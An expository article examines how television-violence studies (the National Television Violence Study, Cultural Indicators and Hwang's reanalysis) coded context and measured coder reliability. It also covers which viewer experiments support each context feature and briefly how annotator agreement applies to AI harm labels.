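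In her table, Hwang reports that 61.2 per cent of good characters' interactions took place in scenes with neither rewards nor punishments, and that 41.4 per cent took place in scenes with punishments. These figures cannot both be right, because no interaction can fall into both groups and together they add up to more than 100 per cent.

Each interaction pairs a perpetrator with a target, so researchers can also see who hurts whom, which Gerbner's risk ratios did not show. In prime time, women and girls were 22.5 per cent of bad characters' victims but only 8.4 per cent of good characters' victims.

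People who cite the study often change the unit without noticing. Kunkel told the Senate that a quarter of violent programmes depicted the use of a gun. King and colleagues write that guns were used in a quarter of incidents, and Education Week's *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children's TV Shows* (1998) reports a gun in one of every four violent depictions. These figures imply very different amounts of gun violence. The totals also vary. Kunkel gives an average of 6,000 violent interactions in a week of programming, while Hwang gives 16,000 for the third year. The smaller number may be a count of scenes, but Kunkel does not explain it in his testimony.

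### How copying a code changes the result

Copying scene codes to interactions also changes the percentages, because each scene then counts once for every interaction in it. Suppose a sample has ten scenes, of which four contain punishment and have six interactions each, and the other six have two interactions each. Punishment occurs in 40 per cent of the scenes, but 67 per cent of the interactions (24 of 36) belong to a scene with punishment.

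The real figures differ in the same way. The scene and programme figures below come from the UCSB Department of Communication and from *Media Violence*, an appendix to a report by the US Surgeon General. The interaction figures come from Hwang.

| Feature | By scene or programme | By interaction |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 73% of scenes | 59–61% |
| Some blood or gore | 14% of scenes | 18–19% |
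| Long-term consequences | 16% of violent programmes | 29–30% |

We would expect this pattern if the scenes and films with the most violence are also the most likely to show blood, punishment and lasting suffering. Some of the difference may have other causes, since the punishment figure comes from the first year and Hwang left out about a quarter of the interactions. But if the measures were as stable as Kunkel describes, the change of year explains little. Both 84 per cent and 70 per cent are accurate, so someone arguing that television ignores the long-term effects of violence can cite either figure.

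Copying can also hide a difference completely. In the first year, the researchers recorded punishment over the whole programme, separately for good and bad characters. By the end of the programme, bad characters were punished 62 per cent of the time and good characters only 15 per cent. In Hwang's figures, 39 per cent of bad characters' interactions and 41 per cent of good characters' interactions take place in scenes with punishment.

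Timing probably accounts for part of this, since many villains are punished in the last ten minutes. But as in the robbery, copying could produce the same result by itself. Heroes and villains fight each other in the same scenes, so they share whatever codes those scenes receive. Hwang found no meaningful difference between good and bad characters in rewards, punishments or humour, but all three are scene codes. Her finding therefore can't show that television treats heroes and villains alike.

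Her significance tests have a related weakness: they treat each interaction as a separate observation, but twelve interactions in one funny scene provide only one observation about humour. With more than 11,000 interactions, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so Hwang ignored differences smaller than five percentage points.

### From separate codes to a high-risk portrayal

The researchers also combined the codes. They were most concerned about portrayals that combine several risky features, which they called "high risk" for children. Education Week lists these features as an attractive perpetrator, violence that seems justified, no punishment and minimal consequences for the victim. "Attractive" here means that viewers are likely to admire or identify with the character, regardless of looks.

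The high-risk rule requires every feature to be present, so one missing feature excludes a portrayal, whereas in Gerbner's Index a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. A painless, unpunished murder by a villain is not high risk, because the villain is not attractive and the story does not present the murder as justified.

How researchers should treat realism depends on the age of the audience. Adults know that a talking mouse is not real, but Hwang points out that preschool children who cannot yet separate fantasy from reality may take such characters as models. About 90 per cent of the violent interactions in her sample of children's programmes occurred in fantasy. Researchers who treated fantasy violence as harmless would therefore dismiss nearly all the violence in programmes made for the viewers they were most worried about.

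According to King and colleagues, half of the high-risk interactions were in children's programmes. Those programmes filled only about 19 per cent of the hours in Hwang's data and contained 37 per cent of the interactions she analysed, so the amount of violence alone does not explain their share. Their young characters may be part of the reason. *Engaging in violence on American television* (Wilson, Colvin and Smith, 2002) found that child perpetrators were more often attractive than adult ones, less likely to be punished, and less likely to cause their victims serious consequences. Child perpetrators also appeared disproportionately on programmes and channels aimed at children.

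The officer's shot in the robbery looks like a clear case because he is the hero, the story presents the shot as right, the robber is barely hurt and nobody objects. But a program that took "punishment present" from the scene would reject the shot because it would treat the violence as punished. To avoid this, coders would have to record which character was punished.

It is also uncertain how much combining these features adds to the risk. Hwang notes that most experiments had varied only one or two features at a time, and she asks which feature matters most and whether each additional one multiplies the risk. Until someone tests this, "high risk" is a reasonable rule for sorting portrayals, but it does not measure how much more dangerous the high-risk ones are.

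### Are "good" and "justified" two measurements or one?

The high-risk rule counts an attractive perpetrator and a justified act as two features, but Hwang's reanalysis gives a reason to doubt that they are separate. She defined good perpetrators as those who act benevolently, help others or consider others' needs, and bad ones as those who act mainly in their own interest with little regard for anyone else. In the stories, 64.1 per cent of the good characters' violence was presented as justified, compared with 5.2 per cent of the bad characters'. Similarly, 56.9 per cent of the good characters' violent acts were intended to protect life, compared with 6.0 per cent of the bad characters'.

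Her totals of 4,731 interactions with good perpetrators and 7,200 with bad ones allow a rough check on the overlap:

| | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Good perpetrator | about 3,030 | about 1,700 |
| Bad perpetrator | about 370 | about 6,830 |

Guessing "unjustified" every time would be right in about 71 per cent of cases. Guessing "justified" for every good character and "unjustified" for every bad one would raise that to about 83 per cent, so a perpetrator's orientation is informative, but relying on it still gives the wrong answer in about one case in six.

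Nearly all the information that the justification code adds is about good characters, because the code is easy to predict once a coder has entered "bad". For a good character, it distinguishes an officer who shoots an armed robber from one who beats a suspect in a cell. More than a third of good characters' violence was unjustified, and these roughly 1,700 interactions are the best reason to keep both codes.

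The overlap has two possible explanations. Writers may give good characters good reasons to fight, in which case the codes accurately describe a pattern in television. Or coders may infer one answer from the other. For example, they might see a man shoot a kidnapper, decide that he is good because he saved the child, and then decide that the shot was justified because he is good. The same coders recorded both features from the same scenes, so the data can't separate these explanations. The coders agreed with one another more often on justification than on orientation, which suggests that they were not simply copying one answer from the other. A proper test would have one group judge the characters from their non-violent scenes and another group judge the violence without knowing who was the hero.

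Hwang's comparison probably overstates the overlap across all violence because it leaves out characters coded as neutral or as both good and bad. For these characters, orientation is the least reliable indicator of whether the story presents a particular act approvingly.

### What disappeared when "good" absorbed "good and bad"

Hwang reanalyzed the data because the study's own reports had combined "good" and "good and bad" characters into one group. That group includes both a doctor who defends her patients and a detective who protects the innocent but also tortures suspects, so the reports could not show how often purely good characters use violence, or in what context.

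Suppose good characters commit 75 violent acts, of which 48 (64 per cent) are justified, and mixed characters commit 25, of which 5 (20 per cent) are justified. Merging the two groups into "attractive characters" leaves only the totals of 100 acts and 53 justified acts. These totals would be the same if both groups had a rate of about 53 per cent, so a reader can't tell whether television presents violence as justified more often when good characters commit it than when mixed characters do.

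Even the size of the merged group is unclear. Hwang quotes the study as finding good perpetrators in 28 per cent of 16,000 interactions, which is 4,480. That group also includes the mixed characters, so it should be larger than her own count of purely good perpetrators, which is 4,731.

She could undo the merger because the database had kept the coders' four separate values. But she excluded the mixed characters from her comparison. The original reports count these characters' violence with the heroes', and the reanalysis omits it, so neither shows how often a story sides with a violent character who is both good and bad.

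## Reliability tests: how far coders agree

Every figure on context in the National Television Violence Study was based on students' judgments, for example that a shooting was justified or that a victim showed no pain. The researchers ran reliability tests to find out how often another student would have made the same judgment.

### Percent agreement and the allowance for chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of units that coders coded the same way. Suppose two coders watch 100 scenes and record whether each contains humour. They agree that humour is absent from 96 scenes and present in one, and they differ on the other three, so percent agreement is 97 per cent.

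Agreement on 97 of 100 scenes sounds excellent, but in 96 of them neither coder saw any humour. At least one coder saw humour in four scenes, and they agreed on only one of those. Someone who marked humour "absent" every time without watching would match either coder on at least 96 scenes.

A chance-corrected coefficient compares the disagreement between the coders with the disagreement we would expect if they had handed out the same codes at random. Gerbner and colleagues give the general form:

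$$\text{coefficient} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the expected disagreement. The result is 1 when coders always agree, 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, and negative when they agree less than that.

In the example, $D_o$ is 3/100, or 0.03. The coders entered 200 codes between them, and five of these were "present": two for the scene they agreed on and one for each disputed scene. To find $D_e$, imagine writing the 200 codes on slips of paper and drawing two. The probability that the slips differ is

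$$D_e = 2 \times \frac{5}{200} \times \frac{195}{199} \approx 0.049$$

Krippendorff's alpha is therefore 1 − 0.03/0.049, or about 0.39. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, is calculated as if we put the first slip back before drawing the second, and comes to 0.38.

If about half the scenes had contained humour and the coders had still disagreed on three scenes, percent agreement would again be 97 per cent, but alpha would be 0.94. A rare category also makes alpha unstable. If the coders had agreed that one of the three disputed scenes was funny, alpha would have risen from 0.39 to 0.66. A reliability test therefore needs far more material for a rare feature than for a common one.

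Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, report general agreement that reliability measures are too liberal without a correction for chance and too conservative with one. The correction assumes that the coders' "absent" codes could have matched by luck, although the coders may have watched closely and found no jokes. A researcher who says that humour is rare in these scenes can rely on the 97 per cent figure, but one who wants to study the funny scenes cannot, because two careful coders would list quite different scenes.

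There is no official minimum for acceptable agreement. According to a review that Lombard and colleagues cite, everyone would accept a coefficient of .90 and most people would accept .80, but opinions differ widely about lower values. Researchers often accept .70 in exploratory work, and they tend to accept lower values for stricter coefficients.

### Ordered codes, and another alpha

Coders can only agree or disagree about humour because it has two values. Pain has four, so the size of a disagreement can vary. Two coders who enter "none" and "mild" are closer than two who enter "none" and "extreme", but percent agreement counts both pairs equally as disagreements.

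Krippendorff's alpha can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. The researcher assigns a distance to each pair of codes and weights every disagreement, observed or expected, by the square of that distance. For ordered categories, the distance between two levels depends on how many of the coders' answers fall between them. If coders use all four levels of a scale from "none" to "extreme" equally often, neighbouring levels are one step apart and the two ends are three steps apart. Confusing "none" with "extreme" then counts nine times as much as confusing "none" with "mild".

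Suppose two coders rate the pain of 40 victims on a four-level scale from "none" to "extreme", disagree on eight victims, and together use each level equally often. Percent agreement is 80 per cent, and alpha is .74 if it ignores the order of the levels, whichever levels the coders confuse. If alpha takes the order into account, it is .92 when all eight disagreements are between neighbouring levels and .29 when all eight are between "none" and "extreme".

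Cronbach's alpha is a different coefficient with a similar name. Gerbner and colleagues reported a Cronbach's alpha of .89 for the Violence Index in prime time, which shows that the Index's five parts rise and fall together, not that two coders would record the same violence.

Lombard and colleagues call Cronbach's alpha inappropriate for measuring agreement between coders, because it measures only whether their scores vary together. If one coder rates every victim's pain one level higher than the other does, Cronbach's alpha is a perfect 1, even though they never agree.

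### Pairs of coders at Cultural Indicators

For each yearly sample, the Cultural Indicators team recruited 12 to 16 coders and trained them for about four weeks. After some introductory sessions, the team divided the coders into random pairs. Every pair coded the same ten programmes, which the whole staff had already coded, and submitted one joint answer. The pairs then discussed their difficulties with a staff member, and the team revised its instructions if the results showed that they needed changing.

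Pairs that passed this stage coded the season's programmes, and two pairs independently coded every programme. The coefficients therefore cover the whole sample rather than a few test tapes. Gerbner and colleagues rejected simple percent agreement as inadequate and used chance-corrected coefficients suited to each item's scale:

| Item | 1969–76 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Character's race | .89 | .94 |
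| Tone of the programme, comic to serious | .83 | .88 |
| Seriousness of the violence | .78 | .74 |
| Number of violent actions | .75 | .86 |
| Character is "good" or "bad" | .69 | .71 |
| Character suffers violence | .67 | .69 |
| Character's social class | .57 | .53 |

Coders agreed well on tone, so the team could not have defended counting slapstick as violence by arguing that coders couldn't tell a comedy from a serious drama.

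The reliability figure for suffering violence is more worrying because the risk ratios depend on it. If two pairs of coders often disagree about who is a victim, a ratio of −1.07 for men is too close to even to mean much. The ratio of six victims to one perpetrator among older women is less likely to result from such disagreement. Ratios by social class are the least reliable, because the pairs disagreed about both class and who the victims were.

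All these coefficients measure how far one pair of coders agreed with another pair. Two people who talk before they answer can catch each other's mistakes, so the same coders would probably have agreed less often if they had worked alone. This makes the figures hard to compare with those from a study whose coders worked alone.

### Where one act ends and the next begins

Coders have to agree on what counts as a single act before they can agree on whether it was justified. Under the rules of the National Television Violence Study, the robbery described earlier contains three interactions: the threat to the shopkeeper, the punch and the officer's shot. But a coder might reasonably count the threat as part of the punch and record only two.

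Both coders think the officer was justified and the robber was not, but the first reports that a third of the violence was justified and the second reports half. If a researcher compares their sheets line by line, the second line is the punch on one sheet and the shooting on the other. The coders then appear to disagree about justification, the attacker, the target and the weapon, when they only disagreed about where one violent act ends and the next begins.

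Schemes differ in how much judgment coders need to decide where one stretch of violence ends and the next begins. The Cultural Indicators rule depends mainly on who takes part in a fight, and an episode continues if the programme cuts to another scene and back while the action goes on in real time. Coders can apply most of this rule mechanically. In the National Television Violence Study, coders had to judge which breaks in the violence were significant enough to end a scene.

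Smaller units have more boundaries, which gives coders more chances to disagree. The study's researchers tested agreement on 20 programmes. For each programme, they found the number of interactions that trained coders reported most often, then calculated the share of coders whose counts came within 20 per cent of it. Hwang reports that the median share was 68 per cent for interactions and 78 per cent for scenes.

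The 20 per cent margin is stricter for programmes with fewer interactions. If the mode is 40 interactions, any count from 32 to 48 passes, but if the mode is three, only a count of three does.

Two coders can report the same number of violent acts without having marked the same ones. If one records violence at minutes 3, 10 and 20 of a programme and the other at minutes 10, 20 and 31, both report three acts but share only two. The Cultural Indicators coefficient for the number of violent actions does not reflect this disagreement, because it compares totals for each programme. Researchers would have to compare start and end times to detect it.

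Differences in units also make studies hard to compare. King and colleagues, who surveyed New Zealand television in 2003, treat the American study's smallest unit as equivalent to Gerbner's episode, although the robbery counts as three of the American units and two of Gerbner's episodes. British monitoring reports counted scenes, but the New Zealand team had dropped its own scene-level coding because the work was too complex for the time available. The team therefore could not easily convert its incidents into scenes when it compared the two countries, and it warned that counting by scene might make the British totals lower.

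One solution is to have one person mark where each act begins and ends, then give the other coders the same list to code. This makes their answers easy to compare and usually raises agreement. But it hides the first person's choices, and a different list might have produced different percentages.

### Agreement in the National Television Violence Study

The researchers trained 56 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each received about 40 hours of classroom instruction and practised for another 20 hours in a laboratory. Their training totalled about 3,400 hours, more than one person would need to watch every programme in the third year's coded sample.

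In the reliability tests, the researchers compared the coders' answers only after the coders had agreed on the units. Hwang reports the median reliability for each variable across the 20 programmes. The highest medians include 1.0 for the type of act and .95 for the type of perpetrator. Justification and graphicness both have .91, and humour has .90. The medians are lower for likely harm (.77), depicted harm (.76), whether a character is good or bad (.74) and pain (.70).

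In these figures, coders did not consistently agree more about visible things than about moral ones. They agreed more about whether the story presented an act as right than about whether the victim was visibly in pain. The reliability score was only .70 for whether a character worked as a police officer, soldier or official, although that seems like a plain fact.

Coders agree more on justification than on pain partly because justification has two possible values and pain has four, so coders who guess will match more often on justification. Much of the disagreement about pain may also be between neighbouring levels, which would matter little to a researcher who only wants to know whether the victim showed any pain.

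Hwang doesn't name the formula behind these reliability coefficients, but they are almost certainly some form of percent agreement, perhaps with a fixed allowance for the number of categories. The researchers computed a separate coefficient for each of 27 variables in each of the 20 programmes, 540 in all. For the anti-violence theme variable, each coder gives a programme only one code. If all the coders agree, observed and expected disagreement are both zero, so Krippendorff's alpha and Scott's pi would require dividing zero by zero, yet the reported median for this variable is 1.0.

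That makes the perfect score for anti-violence themes much less impressive. Only about 2.5 per cent of the interactions Hwang analysed were in programmes with such a theme. Two coders who each entered "present" at random for 2.5 per cent of items would still agree 95 per cent of the time. Unless the researchers deliberately chose test programmes with an anti-violence theme, few of the 20 are likely to have had one, so a median of 1.0 mostly means that coders could recognise when the theme was absent.

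We can roughly correct for chance agreement on the more common features by estimating it from their frequency in the third-year data. The result depends on whether the published figure is the share of cases in which two coders agreed or, as in the test of units, the share of coders who gave the most common answer. If 91 per cent of coders give one answer and 9 per cent the other, two coders picked at random agree only about 84 per cent of the time. The table shows results for both interpretations.

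| Feature | Share of interactions | Published median | Corrected, if two coders agreed this often | Corrected, if this share gave the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presented as justified | 29% | .91 | .78 | .60 |
| Scene contains humour | 42% | .90 | .80 | .63 |
| Scene shows blood or gore | 19% | .91 | .70 | .46 |

These are estimates, since the test programmes may have differed from the full sample, and the last row combines the four levels of graphicness into two, "none" and "some". But they show how much rarity matters. Justification and gore have the same published score, but gore comes out lower in both columns because it is less common.

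A similar estimate for orientation, which has four values, is about .62 on the first reading, compared with .78 for justification. So even after allowing for chance, coders seem to have found it harder to judge a character than an act.

Disagreement can also build up when researchers combine codes, as they did to measure unrealistic harm. If coders agree on depicted harm 76 per cent of the time and on likely harm 77 per cent of the time, and the disagreements are unrelated, they agree on both only about 59 per cent of the time. Some errors will cancel out, as when a coder rates both kinds of harm one level too high. Others won't matter, because the final measure only records whether the depicted harm is lower than the likely harm. The researchers would still need to test agreement on the combined measure. The high-risk rule needs such a test even more, because it requires several features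 at once.

### Coders chosen to be different

The New Zealand team recruited coders with different backgrounds because earlier research had found that age, sex and culture affected New Zealanders' views of television violence. It began with 24 people: six Māori, six Pacific Islanders, six New Zealanders of European descent and six Asians, split equally between men and women and among three age groups. Twenty-one finished. Each had 15 hours of classes and did about 20 hours of homework watching television.

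All the coders then coded the same episode of *Nikita*, an action series. King and colleagues describe the coders' agreement as "very high", well above the usual standard, and mention an alpha coefficient without specifying which one. It is probably Cronbach's alpha, because the other tests in that part of their report rely on correlations between coders.

The comparison also seems to have used each coder's totals for the episode. Suppose two coders each record 40 male attackers, five female attackers and two deaths. Their totals correlate perfectly, even if they marked different women and different deaths. Totals can also correlate strongly because every coder who watches an action series will record many men with guns and few children with bombs. Coders can therefore disagree about many individual acts even when their totals are highly correlated.

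The team calculated how widely the coders' totals for each category varied relative to the average. It found unacceptable variation only in difficult and often rare categories, especially "don't know". But it also reported considerable difficulty with the age, sex and ethnicity of the people on screen, whereas coders in the American studies agreed well on sex and race. Totals varied somewhat more for pain and harm than for more objective features.

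The team did not manage to analyse the *Nikita* results before the real coding began, so it relied on tutorials to decide which coders were ready. During the coding, a member of the team rechecked 15 minutes of every six hours. The team also looked for contradictions, such as a death coded as no harm, and sent coders back to correct obvious errors. These corrections probably improved the data, but they also mean that some final codes reflect the researchers' judgment as well as the coders'.

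### A good measure, or well-drilled coders?

When researchers spend weeks training coders to give the same answers, a high reliability coefficient might show only that the training worked.

The Cultural Indicators procedure partly supports the objection. Gerbner and colleagues write that when agreement is poor, researchers can revise the instrument or retrain the coders, with dropping the variable or "dismissing the incorrigible coders" as last resorts. The team checked every pair of coders again at the end so it could discard the work of any pair that was out of line, though this happened only twice. Each of these steps raises the agreement coefficient. Some remove real mistakes, but others could remove a coder who understood the scene differently from everyone else.

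There is also some tension between the training and the purpose of the research. The same authors say their method deals with "gross, unambiguous, and commonly understood patterns of portrayal", yet it takes about four weeks to teach coders to record them.

The usual reply is that the training teaches a procedure. Anyone can recognise a punch, but coders have to be taught how a scheme divides a fight into episodes. Learning such rules is no more suspicious than learning to read a thermometer. Without agreement, the data are useless. Lombard and colleagues therefore treat agreement as necessary for a valid measure, but stress that it does not guarantee one.

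This reply works well for units and weapons but less well for justification or humour, where the researcher wants to know how a scene comes across. Lombard and colleagues cite an argument that agreement matters even more for such latent content, because if independent coders draw the same meaning from a scene, other people probably will too. That inference depends on why the coders agree. Fifty-six undergraduates at one California university may agree because the meaning is obvious, because of their training, or because they are similar in age and education.

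A researcher could separate these explanations by measuring agreement both before and after training. If coders already agree about justification on the first day, the training cannot be the reason. The researcher could also send the written rules to a second team that has never met the first. If coders agree as well across teams as within them, the rules are enough. If they agree only within their own team, they are following unwritten habits.

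The New Zealand design suggests a third test, recruiting coders from different backgrounds to see whether they still agree. If the team had compared the coders act by act, agreement would have been strong evidence that the categories mean the same thing to different people. The team's published summary of the tests doesn't show whether, for example, Māori and Asian coders differed systematically about pain or justification.

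The television violence projects published much more about the reliability of their coding than most content analysts have, which is partly why their weak points are visible. Lombard and colleagues cite a review of 163 analyses of news media from 1988 to 1993, in which 51 per cent did not address reliability and more than 80 per cent did not mention training the coders.

### Comparing the figures with AI harm labels

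Developers cannot tell whether annotators of AI data agree as well as television coders did by comparing the two percentages alone. They first need to check how often harm occurs in each set of material. Evaluation datasets often contain a high proportion of harmful or borderline examples, while most ordinary uploads are harmless.

Suppose two annotators each mislabel 5 per cent of harmful items and 5 per cent of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5 per cent of items, however many of the items are harmful. If half are harmful, Krippendorff's alpha is about .81. If only 2 per cent are harmful, alpha falls to about .25, although the annotators are just as accurate, and nearly three-quarters of their "harmful" labels are wrong.

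Agreement also depends on the number of categories. Two annotators may disagree about whether an image belongs under "violence" or "violence/graphic" and still agree that it belongs under one of them. Their agreement will then be higher when the same answers are reduced to a single harmful-or-harmless label than when they are compared on the full list.

Annotators who label posts or single images avoid much of the unitizing problem because each item's boundaries are already set. Annotators of video face it when they have to mark which seconds are violent or who attacked whom. It is easier to agree on a label for a whole clip, but two annotators can both answer "violent" while thinking of different acts.

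The reliability of a label also depends on how many people judged the item. Balagopalan and colleagues collected 20 judgements of every item in each condition. The majority of 20 judgements is steadier than any single judgement, so agreement between individuals would understate the reliability of the combined label. The Cultural Indicators coefficients, which come from pairs, probably overstate reliability.

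A developer can avoid much of this confusion by publishing how many times annotators gave each combination of answers, with separate counts for descriptive and policy labels. Anyone can then calculate percent agreement or alpha. Publishing these counts requires keeping each annotator's original answers, including those that were outvoted.

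## Experiments on viewers: which context features change reactions

The National Television Violence Study drew on 80 experiments to choose context features that matter to viewers. Each experiment had altered the context of media violence and measured the effect. This evidence was needed because coders can agree that a shooting looks justified even if that makes no difference to viewers. *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media* (US Federal Trade Commission, 2000) reprints the predictions that the study drew from these experiments. They cover the study's three harms: learning aggression, fear, and desensitisation (growing used to violence).

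| Feature | Learning aggression | Fear | Desensitisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive perpetrator | More | – | – |
| Attractive victim | – | More | – |
| Justified violence | More | – | – |
| Unjustified violence | Less | More | – |
| Conventional weapons | More | – | – |
| Extensive or graphic violence | More | More | More |
| Realistic violence | More | More | – |
| Rewards | More | More | – |
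| Punishments | Less | Less | – |
| Pain and harm cues | Less | – | – |
| Humour | More | – | More |

A dash in the table means that the researchers either saw no relationship or had too little research to make a prediction. Ten of the eleven features have a prediction for learning aggression, but only two have one for desensitisation. The choice of features therefore rests mainly on evidence about aggression.

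### Violence against someone who deserves it

The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz ran many of the experiments on justification. For *Effects of Film Violence on Inhibitions Against Subsequent Aggression*, Berkowitz and Rawlings (1963) angered students and then showed them a filmed prizefight. Some students heard that the losing fighter was a scoundrel, and others heard a kinder account of him. The students who thought he deserved his beating later gave more hostile ratings to the person who had insulted them.

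*Reactions of Juvenile Delinquents to “Justified” and “Less Justified” Movie Violence* (Berkowitz and colleagues, 1978) used a similar design with young offenders but measured the electric shocks they gave instead of ratings. The experimenter's accomplice insulted some of them and treated the others neutrally. The film groups then watched a short prizefight after reading that the loser was either a callous exploiter or a more sympathetic man. Insulted delinquents who saw the exploiter lose gave the accomplice stronger shocks than a group who saw no film, and somewhat stronger shocks than insulted delinquents who saw the sympathetic man lose.

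Both film groups saw the same punches, so the action on screen can't explain the difference between them. The exploiter's defeat also raised shocks above the level in the group that saw no film, so the difference can't be entirely due to the sympathetic loser calming viewers down. Mueller (1976) notes that Berkowitz and Rawlings suggested an effect of this kind, in which unjustified violence may arouse feelings incompatible with aggression.

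These experiments varied the victim's character, which differs somewhat from what the study's coders recorded as justification. A boxer isn't fighting to protect anyone, as good characters on television often are. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for recording whether the target is good or bad than for recording whether the attacker had a good reason.

*The Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (Anderson, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2003) cites four further sets of results in which apparently justified violence made people more aggressive. In all of them, the participants were already angry and could attack the person who had provoked them, so the effect may not be the same for calm viewers.

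### Reward, punishment and what children remember

*Vicarious Reinforcement and Imitative Learning* (Bandura, Ross and Ross, 1963) reports an experiment with 40 boys and 40 girls from Stanford University's nursery school, with an average age of just over four. One group watched a five-minute television film in which a man attacked another man and took control of his toys. A second group saw the attacker severely punished. A third group saw the two men play vigorously without aggression, and a fourth saw no film. Each child then spent 20 minutes in a playroom with some of the same toys, including an inflatable Bobo doll, while a hidden observer recorded any aggression that matched the film.

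Children who saw the attacker win imitated him more than children who saw him punished. Many children, especially girls, hardly imitated him at all.

Bandura's 1965 follow-up changes how we should read this result. According to Texas Wesleyan University, a second adult in one version of the film called the attacker a "strong champion" and gave him sweets and soft drinks. In another, the adult called him a "big bully" and spanked him with a rolled-up magazine. Again, the children who saw the punishment imitated the attacker less. Then, as UTEP's *Albert Bandura* explains, the researchers offered all the children stickers and juice for each act they could reproduce, and the difference disappeared. The children who saw the attacker punished had learned just as much as the others but had not shown it until they were offered rewards.

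The entry "less" for punishment under "learning aggression" is therefore misleading, because a child may still learn how to hurt someone from a film in which the villain is punished. Seeing aggression punished discouraged children from performing what they had learned, at least until someone offered them a reward for it.

The timing of punishment may also matter. In Bandura's experiment, the attacker was punished within a five-minute film, so a code for punishment in the scene is closer to what the experiments tested than a code for punishment anywhere in the programme.

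### Weapons and pain

The best-known weapons experiment, Berkowitz and LePage's *Weapons as Aggression-Eliciting Stimuli* (1967), tested 100 male students at Wisconsin without showing them a film. Each student wrote down ideas for a publicity campaign. A partner secretly working for the experimenter "evaluated" the ideas by giving the student one electric shock or seven. The student then evaluated the partner's work in the same way. For some students, a shotgun and a revolver lay beside the shock key. The table shows the average number of shocks the students gave.

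| On the table | After receiving one shock | After receiving seven shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Guns said to be the partner's | 2.60 | 6.07 |
| Guns said to be someone else's | 2.20 | 5.67 |
| Nothing | 3.07 | 4.67 |
| Badminton racquets | Not tested | 4.60 |

The men gave more shocks when guns were present only if they had received seven shocks themselves. The other men gave slightly fewer when guns were present, though the difference was too small to be reliable. So even in this experiment, a fixed penalty for "gun present" would be wrong for half the conditions.

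Berkowitz and LePage also discarded 39 men, 21 of them because they were suspicious of the partner. The suspicion came mainly from a detail in the cover story that only the groups with "the partner's" guns heard. Those groups probably lost more sceptics than the others, which weakens the random assignment. Among the angered men, only the group with the partner's guns gave significantly more shocks than the group with an empty table.

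The evidence on pain has a similar gap. Hwang lists two 1971 experiments by Robert Baron to support the prediction that violence without consequences is riskier. In these experiments, the signs of pain came from the person participants believed they were shocking. People may well stop hurting someone who is suffering in front of them, but that is weak evidence about how viewers react to an actor's scream on television.

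Anderson and colleagues found little research that tested the question with media. In two unpublished experiments, angered participants watched a boxing match, and some were then told that the losing boxer had died. Those who were told behaved less aggressively towards the person who had angered them than those who were not. In another study, people listened to a recorded description of a rape. Those who heard that the victim was hurt and disgusted were less accepting of common rape myths than those who heard that she became aroused. This is an effect on attitudes rather than behaviour. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the victim's pain, because the version in which she became aroused itself contained a rape myth.

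Showing pain may also have the opposite effect over time. Anderson and colleagues explain that a viewer who identifies with the attacker may experience the victim's suffering as a kind of punishment, which should discourage imitation. But a viewer who has seen many people bleed and scream may stop feeling the distress that may have kept him from imitating the violence. They think there are too few studies to settle the question.

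The researchers' table lists graphic violence as increasing viewers' aggression and pain as decreasing it. A single shot of a stabbed man who bleeds and cries out contains both. A coder can record the blood and the cry separately, but has no basis for saying which has the stronger effect.

Even the last step in the desensitisation argument, that a weaker emotional response makes viewers violent themselves, has yet to be established, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. In several experiments from the 1970s, children who had just watched a violent clip were slower to call an adult when they saw two younger children fighting, which shows greater tolerance of other people's aggression.

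### Humour, realism and heroes

For humour, Hwang cites Berkowitz (1970) and Baron (1978), who both studied hostile jokes. A comedian who insults people differs from a cartoon character who springs back after an explosion, so these results do not settle the argument between Gerbner and CBS over Bugs Bunny.

Anderson and colleagues cite several studies in which realistic violence increased aggression more than obviously fictional violence did. They add that many experiments have also found effects from violence that nobody could mistake for real life. If they are right, CBS had some reason to treat slapstick as less risky, but that didn't justify leaving it out.

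Several kinds of evidence support recording whether perpetrators are attractive. Children like kind characters more than cruel ones. In one study that Hwang describes, 7- to 12-year-olds more often wanted to be like kind and helpful characters, whether or not those characters used violence. In an experiment by Liss, Reinhardt and Fredriksen (1983), children who watched a cartoon with violent superheroes behaved more aggressively afterwards than children who watched violent cartoons without superheroes. However, the children may have responded to the superheroes' costumes, special powers and exciting music rather than their goodness.

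A character's similarity to the viewer seems to be a poor substitute for attractiveness. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a character's power and charisma may matter more than whether the character shares the viewer's race, age or sex. They describe a study from the early 1970s in which African American children imitated white male actors more than African American ones.

### How large is the effect of violent media?

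Most of the large reviews examine whether violent media make people more aggressive at all. They rely on meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient $r$, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly.

To see what a value means, imagine a large experiment in which half the people watch a violent film, and afterwards we divide everyone into a more aggressive half and a less aggressive half. The share of film viewers who land in the more aggressive half is

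$$50\% + \frac{r}{2} \times 100\%$$

An $r$ of .38 means that 69 per cent of the people who saw the film fall there, compared with 31 per cent of those who did not.

That is the average Paik and Comstock (1994) found for experiments in their meta-analysis of 217 studies. Anderson and colleagues report that the average was .32 when the outcome was physical violence against a person. For criminal violence it was .13, which corresponds to a split of about 57 to 43. The average was .19 for surveys, which compare people's viewing habits with their behaviour.

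Later averages are mostly lower. Attachment Parenting International's *Exposure to media violence* quotes a summary of more than 400 studies that gives .19 for aggressive behaviour and .27 for angry feelings. *Violent Media and Hostile Appraisals* combines 37 studies with 10,410 participants and finds an average of .20 between violent media and a tendency to see others' ambiguous actions as hostile.

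None of these averages shows that a context feature changes viewers' reactions, because comparing people who saw a violent film with people who saw a travel film cannot isolate the effect of humour or pain in the violent film. *Television Viewing and Aggression* (2008) reports that little research had examined the conditions that strengthen, weaken or even reverse the effect of violent television, because researchers had concentrated on whether the effect existed.

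### The case against

The Federal Trade Commission summarises two other explanations that the psychologist Jonathan Freedman offers for the laboratory results. The first is that a violent film is more exciting than a quiet one, and excited children do everything more vigorously. The second is that children do what they think the researcher wants. An adult who shows a child a film of people hitting a doll, then leads the child to the same doll, suggests fairly strongly that the child should hit it too.

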